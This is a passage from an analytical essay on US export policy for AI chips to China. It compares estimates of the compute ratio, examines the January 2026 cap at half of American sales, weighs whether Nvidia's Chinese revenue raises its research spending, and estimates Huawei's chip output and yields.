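Sales on this scale did not happen. Chinese officials let in the first H200s in August 2026, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each buyer had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne. McGuire had called Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. But Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington offered better chips, which suggests it also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

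AsiaOne also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimated China's own 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. If Beijing approved the chips, China could import the equivalent of about a year and a half of domestic production at once, so the low sales of 2026 are weak evidence that the danger has passed.

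### Why the published ratios disagree

Estimates of the American advantage range from less than 2:1 to almost 50:1, in large part because they count different things.

Khan and colleagues counted one year's new chips. The ratio for installed chips is lower, because China's existing stock includes chips bought before the controls tightened, smuggled in, or obtained from TSMC through front companies. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a guest commentary in the online AI policy magazine AI Frontiers, put the ratio of American to Chinese compute at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April.

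Epoch AI's figures give a similar range. Its estimate that China has just over 5% of the world's AI compute leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates these at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total, and including them raises China's share to about 7.5%. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than two thirds of the world's total. The American share is therefore between two thirds and 92.5%, which gives the United States an advantage of between about 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

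CNAS used Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, in which the United States had 74.4% of the world's compute in early 2025 and countries other than the United States and China had 11.5%. That leaves about 14% for China, a US-to-China ratio of about 5 to 1. The data predate most of the 2025 construction boom.

ITIF puts the shares of data-centre capacity at 44% and about a quarter, a ratio of less than 2 to 1, but its figures seem to include many data centres with few AI chips.

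| Estimate | What it counts | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | New AI compute in 2026, without exports or smuggling | 21–49 to 1 |
| AI Frontiers | Installed AI compute, early 2026 | 9–12 to 1 |
| CNAS, from Epoch AI's data | AI supercomputers, early 2025 | about 5 to 1 |
| ITIF | Capacity of all data centres | under 2 to 1 |

The ratios from Khan and colleagues and from AI Frontiers are compatible, because a larger lead in new chips raises the lead in installed chips only gradually. If the United States started with 10 times as many installed chips as China, then tripled its stock in a year while obtaining 21 times as many new chips as China, its advantage in installed chips would grow to about 15 to 1.

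### The cap at half of American sales

The Trump administration's rule of January 2026 is a compromise between free sales and a ban. It covers chips up to roughly the H200's level that were already on sale in the United States. For each chip, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter to show that the total processing power sent to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The limit is cumulative, counted from the chip's first American sale.

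CNAS estimated that this would let China buy about 890,000 H200-equivalents. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025, and sales of AMD's MI325X, the other main chip that the policy favours, were equivalent to another 97,000. CNAS assumed that 85% of these went to American users, and China could buy half that number. The total would be 2.3 million if officials also approved every other chip that the rule newly covers, including the H100. McGuire assumed higher American purchases and estimated that China could buy about a million H200s and possibly another million H100s.

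McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, calculated that a million H200s would add 250% to the compute China would install in 2026 from its own chips. In December, he had estimated that three million H200s would triple that compute. The effect per chip looks larger in the newer estimate mostly because the earlier one assumed a very generous figure for Huawei's production.

American buyers had largely moved on to Blackwell by early 2025, so their total purchases of H200s have almost stopped growing, and so has the cap. It now works like a fixed quota that matters less as American compute expands. Extending the formula to newer chips would make the cap grow again. McGuire estimated that half of American purchases of the GB300, a Blackwell chip, would come to 2.5 million chips in 2027. That would increase the compute China installed that year by more than 1,000%. The AI Overwatch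 Act would prevent such an extension for as long as its ban lasted.

The cap is also easy to check, since this requires only the seller's shipping records. Other conditions in the rule are much harder to verify. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, at a time when the factories are fully booked. It must also describe how its Chinese customers will keep military users, including remote ones, off the chips. McGuire thinks that applying the conditions faithfully would block most or all exports, while applying them loosely would achieve little. CNAS adds that the administration can change the rule or approve sales above the cap at any time.

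### What the cap does to a 10 to 1 advantage

A simplified example shows how much the cap matters. Suppose the United States has 13 million H100-equivalents, about three quarters of Stanford HAI's world total, China has 1.3 million, and each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. If China received the 890,000 H200s at once, its stock would rise to 2.19 million and the U.S. advantage would fall from 10:1 to 5.9:1.

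The next calculation spreads the deliveries over a year. It assumes that the American stock triples to 39 million, matching Epoch AI's estimate of the world's growth rate in 2025. It also assumes that China makes 390,000 H200-equivalents itself, that nobody smuggles chips, and that the exports come from extra production, so American buyers get no fewer chips.

| Exports to China during the year | Chinese stock at the end (millions) | American advantage at the end |
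|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 23 to 1 |
| 890,000 (the cap for the H200 and MI325X) | 2.58 | 15 to 1 |
| 2.3 million (the cap for all the chips covered) | 3.99 | 10 to 1 |
| 3 million (McGuire's scenario) | 4.69 | 8 to 1 |

Supporters of capped sales can point out that the advantage still grows, from 10:1 to 15:1. Opponents can answer that it would have reached 23:1 without the sales. Both are correct, and which comparison matters depends on whether 10:1 is already enough.

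The result depends on how fast the American stock grows. If it only doubled, the cap would leave the advantage at 10 to 1, where it began. The same exports matter less if the stock grows faster, and it has been growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice the main cap.

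In this example, the H200 cap slows the growth of the American advantage without reversing it. Applying the same formula to Blackwells would be far more dangerous. Each GB300 equals about 3.5 H200s, so 2.5 million of them would add nearly 9 million H200-equivalents, more than three times the Chinese stock in the second row of the table.

### Proposals that set the ratio directly

The January rule ties exports to American purchases of the same chip, but those purchases have no fixed relation to the compute advantage. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had already proposed a more direct approach in an August 2025 letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

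Under his plan, the United States would sell only chips at most marginally better than the best China can produce in commercially relevant numbers, judged by processing power, memory speed and two other measures. It would also limit China's total compute, including both domestic production and American imports, to 10% of America's. The intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year. According to AI Frontiers, sales would stop whenever the American compute advantage fell below 10 to 1 and resume when it rose above that.

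Moolenaar's letter doesn't specify whether the 10% applies to installed chips or new ones. It refers to the compute that a country possesses, which suggests installed chips, but then adds up production and sales, which suggests new ones. A 10% limit on new chips would leave room for large exports if the ratio for new chips is 21 to 1 or more, while a limit on installed chips would leave little room or none if that ratio is between 9 and 12 to 1. Moolenaar opposed the H200 decision. In December, he wrote again for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), arguing that total computing power drives progress, however efficient each chip is.

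AI Frontiers also proposes tying exports to the best chip that China mass-produces, but allows a slightly lower advantage of 8 or 9 to 1. The proposal assumes the administration is committed to exports and seeks the least harmful way to allow them. Tying quality to Chinese chips would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without passing on every improvement in American design. Counting only mass-produced chips would stop Chinese companies from qualifying for better imports with a chip they can make only in tiny numbers.

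This rule, applied strictly, would stop H200 sales, since the H200 has about a third more processing power than the Ascend 910C. Nvidia would have to design another chip for China, with performance between the H20 and the H200. The permitted level would also rise slowly, because Huawei doesn't expect to match the H200 until the Ascend 960.

The two parts of such a plan can conflict. Huawei's output counts towards China's total, so every Ascend chip it makes leaves less room for American chips. A 10 to 1 floor would therefore push Nvidia out of the Chinese market just as Huawei became a serious competitor there, which is when supporters of exports most want Nvidia in it. A government that adopts the floor has to put protecting the ratio ahead of displacing Huawei.

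### Counting China's chips

Any fixed ratio needs an estimate of Chinese compute, and the available data are poor. According to AI Frontiers, the Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. McGuire reports that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, so the 800,000 figure may be what Huawei could have made with enough memory. Anyone setting a ratio would have to choose an estimate and revise it if China's memory supply improved.

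Smuggled chips are even harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. In the earlier calculation, the low figure gives an American advantage of between 11:1 and 15:1, at which Moolenaar's floor would allow sales, and the high figure gives between 6:1 and 8:1, at which the floor would already have stopped them. Trade statistics help a little. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, a gap that Epoch AI thinks is consistent with smuggling.

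Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, which a count of chips inside China would miss. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule should reduce this access, and the licence applications may show officials how much there is.

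AI Frontiers doubts that intelligence agencies are the right bodies to produce an annual estimate, because they do little commercial analysis. An error would affect a year of licences, and the chips would keep working long after officials had corrected it. More frequent estimates that also draw on industry sources would limit the damage. Officials would still have to choose which way to err. If they want a ratio of at least 10 to 1 and set the floor at 12 to 1, a moderate undercount of Chinese chips does no harm, but Nvidia loses some sales that would have been safe. Losing those sales is much less harmful than selling too many chips, because Washington can permit more exports the following year but cannot take back chips already sold.

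## Does export revenue raise research spending?

Chinese sales raise research spending only if Nvidia spends the income on research it would otherwise have skipped. Some of that income may not fund extra research, because the US government takes a share and Nvidia might have earned the rest from other customers anyway.

### ITIF's $14 billion

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (November 2025) estimates what American chip companies would lose if they could sell nothing in China. Chinese customers bought $151.3 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them, worth about $77 billion. American chip companies spent 17.7% of their revenue on research that year. At that rate, losing their Chinese sales would cut research spending by $13.6 billion, which ITIF rounds to $14 billion. The industry's research budget would fall by almost a quarter, from $56.2 billion to about $43 billion.

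The $77 billion covers every kind of chip, including memory for phones and sensors for cars. Logic chips, the category that includes AI chips, make up $26.3 billion of it and would fund $4.7 billion of research at the same rate. ITIF also modelled smaller losses, and estimated that research would fall by about $1.4 billion if American companies lost a tenth of their Chinese sales, or $7.7 billion. That scenario is the closest match to the H200 trade, which would have been worth $9.6 billion a year if Nvidia had kept selling $2.4 billion a quarter, as it did in the quarter to October 2026.

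ITIF also assumes that a company that loses a Chinese customer does not replace it. This is reasonable for a maker of ordinary components with spare capacity, but much less so for a company with a waiting list. The model also keeps the share of revenue that companies spend on research fixed. ITIF calls this conservative because the share would generally fall along with revenue, so research would shrink faster than sales. Nvidia's recent accounts suggest the opposite.

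The model also has a result that weakens the argument that refused sales go to Huawei. ITIF divides the lost sales among foreign competitors by their 2022 market shares, and mainland Chinese companies pick up only $9 billion of the $77 billion. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies take most of the rest. But ITIF leaves out the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Washington does use that rule for AI chips, so Chinese buyers would have fewer foreign suppliers, and Huawei would get a larger share of whatever demand it could meet.

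### BCG's forecast and what followed

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) made a similar forecast in March 2020, when American companies had 48% of the world chip market. It expected them to lose about 8 percentage points within three to five years under the restrictions then in force, which were mostly on Huawei. Under a complete ban on sales to China, it expected them to lose 18 points. BCG expected the lost revenue to force cuts in research, which would then lead to further lost sales.

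The United States never imposed the complete ban, so the larger figure was never tested. The smaller one was wrong. The United States kept its restrictions on Huawei and added much broader ones in 2022 and 2023, yet by 2024 American companies had 50.4% of the world market, according to ITIF. Demand for AI chips had grown enormously by then. The failed forecast shows how little a model based on lost Chinese sales can predict when demand elsewhere is changing fast. It doesn't show that the controls cost American companies no sales, because their share might have been even larger without them.

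### Research spending after the controls

In *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Andreas Schumacher compared companies' research spending in the two years before export restrictions with their spending in the two years after. He read earnings-call transcripts from the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of large chip companies, and grouped the companies by whether managers reported being affected by the May 2019 restrictions on Huawei or by the October 2022 controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Companies that reported neither formed the comparison group.

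After the Huawei restrictions, affected and unaffected companies both raised their research spending by about 30%. Patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. After the 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others. Schumacher found no case of managers telling investors that the controls had reduced innovation.

Export controls did not cause the extra research, and Schumacher does not suggest that they did. The controls covered the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and ChatGPT came out less than two months after Washington announced them, so the companies they affected were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. A fair test would compare these companies with others that sold equally advanced AI chips but faced no controls, and no such companies exist. Schumacher lists government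 chip subsidies as another possible influence.

The comparison may also understate how much export controls can reduce research spending, for two reasons. Nvidia kept selling modified chips to China for most of the two years after October 2022, so it lost fewer sales than the rules seemed to imply. Schumacher also used the index's members as of 30 September 2024, the end of the period, so a company that had shrunk badly after losing Chinese customers might already have dropped out. The study is good evidence that chip companies can increase research spending quickly under export controls, but it cannot show how much more they would have spent without them.

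A broader study, the New York Fed staff report *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), examined American suppliers in all industries whose Chinese customers had come under export controls since 1997. As CSIS notes, the suppliers' share prices fell abnormally, banks lent them less, and their profits and employment declined. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no evidence that they replaced lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. This supports ITIF's assumption of no resale, at least for the average supplier.

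These outcomes don't measure research, but a company with falling profits and less credit will usually find research harder to fund. The size of the effect depends on how much the company relies on bank loans and how hard it is to replace lost customers. Nvidia relies very little on bank loans, because it makes tens of billions of dollars in profit every quarter, and it can replace customers very easily, because it cannot meet the demand for its chips.

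### Why a larger market can matter to a rich company

Export revenue can raise research spending in two ways. It gives a company cash, which matters if the company is short of it. The prospect of more customers also makes a new product more profitable, so even a rich company has a reason to spend more on designing it.

Economists have good evidence for the second effect. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, studied American drug companies. A drug's potential market depends partly on the age of the population, which changes for reasons unrelated to drug research. As the baby boomers aged, the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew, while the market for drugs that young people use shrank. Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% increase in the potential market for a category of drugs led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs in that category.

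That figure does not apply directly to chips. It measures how drug companies divided their efforts among categories, and some of the extra research in a growing category may have replaced research in others.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, followed French exporters whose foreign markets grew or shrank for reasons outside the exporters' control. Companies whose markets grew filed more patents, but the increase came almost entirely from those that were already the most productive. The paper explains this with a model in which a larger market also attracts more competitors, which discourages weaker companies from innovating. The increase in patents appeared two to five years after demand rose, although sales and employment responded immediately.

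The French data are the best academic support for the revenue effect, because Nvidia is the kind of highly productive company that responded. But the incentive to spend on research comes from expected sales of the next design. Nvidia designed the H200 years ago, and selling more of them now does not make the next chip more profitable unless Nvidia expects to sell that one in China too. If a policy let China buy each generation after a fixed delay, Nvidia could reasonably count on some of those sales. But Washington has reversed its policy several times since April 2025, Beijing has held back imports, and Nvidia has now stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips. A company planning a 2029 chip therefore has little reason to include much Chinese revenue in its forecast.

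### What Nvidia does with its money

The $2.4 billion of H200 sales made up 2.1% of Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At ITIF's industry average of 17.7% of revenue spent on research, those sales would pay for $0.42 billion of research, but Nvidia spends a much smaller share of its revenue.

Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion for the quarter, or 7.9% of revenue. That total includes sales, marketing and administration as well as research. In the year to January 2025, research made up $12.9 billion of the company's $16.4 billion in operating expenses, according to its annual report. If research still makes up a similar share, it now takes a little over 6% of revenue.

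The year-over-year change is more informative than the average. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by $58.8 billion in a year, while its operating expenses rose by $3.4 billion, or about 5.8 cents per extra dollar of revenue. This overstates the effect of revenue on research, because Nvidia would have wanted to spend more on new designs anyway as competition and demand grew.

The government's 25% share, taken as a tariff, reduces these amounts further. Buyers may pay part of it through higher prices, but if Nvidia pays all of it on the full sale price, $1.8 billion remains.

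| Assumption about research spending | From $2.4 billion of sales | From $1.8 billion, after the government's share |
|---|---|---|
| 17.7% of revenue (ITIF's industry average) | $0.42 billion | $0.32 billion |
| 7.9% of revenue (all of Nvidia's operating expenses) | $0.19 billion | $0.14 billion |
| 5.8% of revenue (Nvidia's extra operating expenses per extra dollar) | $0.14 billion | $0.10 billion |

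These sums equal 1% to 5% of Nvidia's operating expenses for the quarter. All are smaller than the government's share, which would be $0.6 billion. If Congress spent that share on research, the tariff could fund more research than Nvidia's Chinese sales do.

Nvidia also had far more cash than it chose to spend on research. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter through buybacks and dividends, about three times its total operating expenses. In September the board authorized another $150 billion in share buybacks, leaving $227.3 billion available at the end of October, equal to more than six years of operating expenses at the current rate. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Kress said the company planned to return at least half of its free cash flow to shareholders. If Nvidia treats Chinese revenue like any other, most of the profit from it will go to shareholders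 or into the company's investments.

Extra revenue may still raise Nvidia's research spending despite the buybacks, because managers often set research budgets as a rough share of expected sales. Nvidia's operating expenses have grown quickly alongside its revenue. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, expected these expenses to rise by a little over 50% in the financial year ending January 2027, partly because Nvidia was making a wider range of products. But a company that returns this much cash to shareholders is not passing up promising designs for lack of money. Its research is more likely to be limited by the number of good engineers it can hire and the time a new chip takes to develop.

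Larger sales to China would have a larger effect on spending. Huang put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in 2025. If Nvidia sold that much in a year, the last two rows of the table imply between $2.2 billion and $4 billion of extra spending, depending on the rate and on who pays the tariff. That would add between 6% and 11% to Nvidia's current operating expenses and could pay for a substantial extra design project. At the same prices, however, Nvidia would have to ship about five times as many chips to China each quarter as it did in the October quarter.

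AMD's MI325X chip also qualifies under the January 2026 rule. AMD spent $6.5 billion on research in 2024, about a quarter of its $25.8 billion in revenue, so an extra dollar of sales probably matters more to its research than to Nvidia's. A stronger AMD would also add to the American chip lead, but its sales to China are a small part of the trade.

### When every chip already has a buyer

The table counts all the Chinese revenue as extra. That is correct for a company with idle factories, because a sale to China brings in the full price of the chip. But if a company already sells every chip it can make, a chip sold to China is one that another buyer doesn't get, and the extra revenue is only the difference between what the two buyers would pay.

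Nvidia is much closer to the second situation. In August Kress forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% in the year to January 2028 and called this "a supply-constrained outlook". Customers' forecasts implied that revenue could double. Huang said on the same call that the company had secured a lot of supply but needed "a lot more". Kress expected the shortage to last until at least the end of that financial year.

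Nvidia's supply shortage had eased slightly by November. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reported that the company had raised its growth forecast to 75%. Nvidia expects about $424 billion of revenue in the year ending January 2027, so 75% growth would bring in $741 billion the following year. If customers still want enough chips to double revenue to $847 billion, as they did in August, Nvidia will have to turn away about $106 billion of orders, eleven times what a full year of H200 sales to China would earn at the October quarter's rate.

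Whether selling an H200 leaves less supply for other buyers depends on which of its parts are scarce. The main shortage is in memory, where Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" that she expected to worsen into 2027. The H200 and the B300 both use a type of high-bandwidth memory called HBM3E, so memory for one could often have gone into the other. Rubin chips use the newer HBM4 and a more advanced logic process, so Nvidia cannot put H200 parts into them. But memory makers and TSMC decide how much factory space to give each generation, and the longer H200 orders continue, the more they compete with Rubin for that space.

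To estimate roughly how much the competition for parts matters, suppose Nvidia could have used the scarce parts in its $2.4 billion of H200s to make $2.4 billion of chips for other buyers. At its average gross margin of 74.8%, those chips would have earned a gross profit of $1.8 billion. The H200s would have earned only $1.2 billion if they cost the same to make and Nvidia paid the whole tariff. Kress said in August that Hopper shipments to China did lower the company's gross margin.

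On these assumptions, selling to China raises Nvidia's profit only if the company would otherwise have used less than about two thirds of the parts elsewhere. If it would have used half, $2.4 billion of sales adds $0.3 billion of gross profit, so applying the table's 17.7% or 5.8% to the full $2.4 billion would greatly overstate the effect on research spending.

Nvidia lobbied hard for these sales, which suggests that it didn't expect to lose money on them. It may have had parts it could not easily use elsewhere, or accepted lower profits to keep Chinese developers on CUDA. Finished H200s are a different case from new production, because leaving them in a warehouse benefits neither Nvidia nor its customers. However, buyers outside China would probably take many of them, since Nvidia reports that cloud companies are using all its chips at full capacity.

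The shortage could also end sooner than Nvidia expects, because some of the demand depends on its own financial support. Kress said that AI developers receiving such support would account for roughly a quarter of the business in the following year. On November's forecast, that is about $185 billion of sales. Without those sales, demand would fall from $847 billion to $662 billion, well below the $741 billion Nvidia expects to be able to supply. The expected shortage therefore depends on AI developers continuing to raise money and pay for chips.

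Export revenue would be worth much more in a downturn. Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's agreements with its suppliers run to the end of the decade. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's November filing, puts Nvidia's supply commitments at $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. If American customers cut their orders, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for parts, and Chinese buyers could help it avoid large losses, which lead companies to cut research. ITIF's argument would fit Nvidia best in that situation, but the company was not in it in November 2026.

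### From better chips to better models

Any extra research funded by Chinese sales takes years to reach AI developers. According to Kerravala, Nvidia has already set its plans through Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman, its next generation, in 2028. More money might help it finish those chips on time or improve their software. A new design prompted by this year's sales would probably arrive in 2029 or later, which fits the delay of two to five years in the French data.

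American developers gain a real advantage if they get new chips well before Chinese developers do. Nvidia claims that its Vera Rubin systems process 30 times as much per megawatt as the previous generation. But Nvidia would have built Rubin without the H200 sales, so the relevant gain is how much sooner an extra 1% to 5% of research spending would deliver a later generation. If that spending shortened a two-year development cycle by the same 1% to 5%, American developers would get the chips one to five weeks earlier. Development doesn't speed up in exact proportion to spending, though, and extra money often speeds up a well-funded project by less.

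Some of Nvidia's research also helps Chinese developers directly. Export rules can keep a better chip out of China, but improvements to CUDA's libraries speed up existing chips, including the H200s in Chinese data centres. In August Kress listed the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax among the leading open models that run on Nvidia hardware. Software research therefore adds less to the American lead than chip research does.

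Nvidia can affect model research more quickly by funding the companies that do it. Kress told investors in August that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. It had also arranged for six investment firms to set up financing that would raise more than $500 billion from outside investors to build data centres for these developers. For one developer, Nvidia was guaranteeing part of the borrowing for almost two gigawatts of computing capacity. Kress said the developers' growth was limited by compute, not by their technology or customer demand.

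Nvidia could have made the $50 billion of investments without selling anything to China. The sum is about twenty times what it earned from H200 sales there in the October quarter, and Kress described the investments as "a small fraction" of the free cash flow Nvidia expected over the same period. Nvidia was also returning cash to shareholders at the time. If Chinese revenue had paid for the investments, the link between chip exports and the American model lead would be much stronger than the research figures suggest.

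While supply is short, Nvidia's investments in AI developers mainly change who gets chips and add few new ones. A developer with Nvidia's backing can buy servers that would otherwise have gone to a bank or a cloud company, and it is more likely to use them to train a leading model. This can lengthen the American model lead even if total American compute stays the same. Sales to China work against this when the exported chips need the same memory as chips for American developers, because each H200 shipped there leaves Nvidia slightly less to allocate to the developers it finances.

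American developers are also reducing their dependence on Nvidia's research. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out on the August call that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing their own chips despite Nvidia's investments in them. Google already trains its models on chips it designed itself. It pays for their development mostly from advertising and cloud revenue, and none of the money comes from H200 sales to China.

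## Does withholding chips speed up the rival's own chip industry?

Huang thinks American bans have strengthened Huawei, while McGuire thinks Huawei is falling further behind. Both could be right, because an industry can grow quickly and still lose ground to a competitor that grows faster. But they disagree about whether Chinese chipmakers would have grown more slowly if Chinese companies had been free to buy American chips.

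The effect of withholding chips depends on whether demand or production limits Huawei's sales. Suppose Huawei can make 1.5 million chips a year, Chinese buyers want 2.5 million, and Nvidia sells them the equivalent of 600,000 Huawei chips. Buyers still want 1.9 million from Huawei, so it sells everything it makes. If buyers wanted only 1.8 million in total, the same imports would leave Huawei with 300,000 unsold chips. Even during a shortage, imports could slow Huawei by letting Chinese developers put off rewriting their software for its Ascend chips.

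### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

The best evidence on how Chinese firms respond to export controls comes from a US regulation of June 2007, studied in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The regulation required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods would go to military users in China. After public comments, officials dropped 18 of the draft's 77 categories of goods and restricted the other 59.

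The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported restricted goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only goods from the dropped categories, and measured how the difference between the two groups changed after the rule. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the firms and any trend they shared. The researchers also allowed for anything that affected all firms in a county in a given year, such as a local subsidy.

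The rule cut the value of the controlled goods that the affected firms imported from the United States by 89.5%. The value they imported from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. Compared with the other group, the affected firms raised their research spending by 49.1% and filed 41.3% more patent applications. Applications related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1% and those on other subjects by 41.6%, so the firms were doing more than replacing what they had lost.

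The closest parallel to Huawei is the group of Chinese companies that made the restricted goods and sold them to affected firms. Their patent applications related to those goods rose by 361%, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, which implies a starting level of about 0.02. Across the 1,321 affected suppliers in the sample, that is about 90 extra applications a year. The researchers inferred who supplied whom from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule, so some of these suppliers may have won their customers because they had already innovated.

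The evidence that patenting rose is stronger than the evidence that research spending did. When the researchers paired each affected firm with a similar firm from the comparison group, patent applications still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Applications that the Chinese authorities later granted also rose, which makes it less likely that firms were only copying foreign designs. The disruption also reduced the affected firms' sales by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

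### How far the 2007 result applies to AI chips

A Chinese AI developer that can't buy Nvidia's H200 has a reason to get Huawei's Ascend chips working, and Huawei gains a customer who will report their faults.

The size of the effect can't be applied to AI chip production, partly because patents measure effort, not production. A company can file more patents by hiring engineers, but it can't make more AI chips without memory and time on a lithography machine. The study also compares firms with one another, so it can't show how much research rose in China as a whole. If the affected firms hired engineers away from other companies, the national increase was smaller than the comparison suggests. Officials chose which goods to restrict mainly by their military usefulness, so Beijing may have been subsidising the same goods for its own reasons, which could explain some of the increase.

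The 2007 rule also cut off most of the American supply and stayed in force. The choice over AI chips in 2026 is between a ban and capped sales of an older chip, and buyers know Washington could stop those sales again. Even if the bans since 2022 sped Huawei up, resuming sales wouldn't necessarily slow it down. Its engineers would keep what they had learned, and its customers would keep the software they had written.

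### Beijing's plans and Chinese companies' plans

China's policy of making its own chips began eight years before the American controls on AI chips of October 2022, so the controls can't have caused it. The $47 billion fund that Mueller cites was the third round of a state chip fund that Beijing set up in 2014. In 2015, the government's *Made in China 2025* plan set a target for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components by 2025.

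American restrictions may have persuaded Chinese companies to buy from the domestic chip industry that the state was funding. Before the restrictions, a Chinese internet company had little commercial reason to buy a worse chip just to help the government build that industry. According to *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, many technology companies first grasped the danger concretely in May 2019, when Washington restricted sales to Huawei.

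Beijing can also create demand for Chinese chips by telling public bodies to buy them. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected the two companies to dominate Chinese sales of AI servers as the government pushed for self-reliance. Tom's Hardware reports analysts' forecasts of a 90% share for Chinese chipmakers in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But a 90% share would be weak evidence that the industry was growing quickly, because Huawei and Cambricon could reach it without making more chips if Beijing kept Nvidia out.

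### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four for 2025, a year that is already over.

| Estimate | AI chips in 2025 | AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all of China) | 200,000 | none given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | none given |
| McGuire, main case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, deliberately high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
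| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

McGuire collected the first two estimates in December 2025. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 for that year, the same as McGuire's deliberately high figure. This seems at first to support Huang's view, since Huawei made far more chips under the controls than American officials had expected.

But many of those chips contained foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, which found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in violation of American rules. At two dies per chip, that is enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs. Much of the growth in output therefore came from stockpiled foreign parts rather than from Chinese factories.

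The same is true to a lesser extent of 2026. Epoch AI built its estimate of 1.5 million chips from the memory available for each model:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory
- 430,000 older 910Cs, using leftover and smuggled foreign memory
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled memory

A third of the chips depended on stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out by the end of the year. Together the 1.5 million chips have the processing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship.

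That is still more than twice the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expected China to make in 2026. With the higher figure, the American advantage in the earlier example, which started at 10 to 1, would end the year at 18 to 1 without any exports, instead of 23 to 1. Uncertainty about Huawei's output changes the ratio more than half as much as exports under the main cap, which lowered it to 15 to 1.

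### Yields and memory

SMIC makes Huawei's logic dies without the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but these are more likely to contain a flaw, and it chose smaller ones. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400.

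By using smaller dies, Huawei gave up some processing power per chip to get more working chips. Suppose SMIC's wafers average 0.2 serious flaws per square centimetre, scattered at random. (The rate is invented, because neither company publishes its yields.) About 26% of the larger dies would have no flaw, compared with 45% of the smaller ones, and a wafer would produce nearly three times as many good small dies as good large ones.

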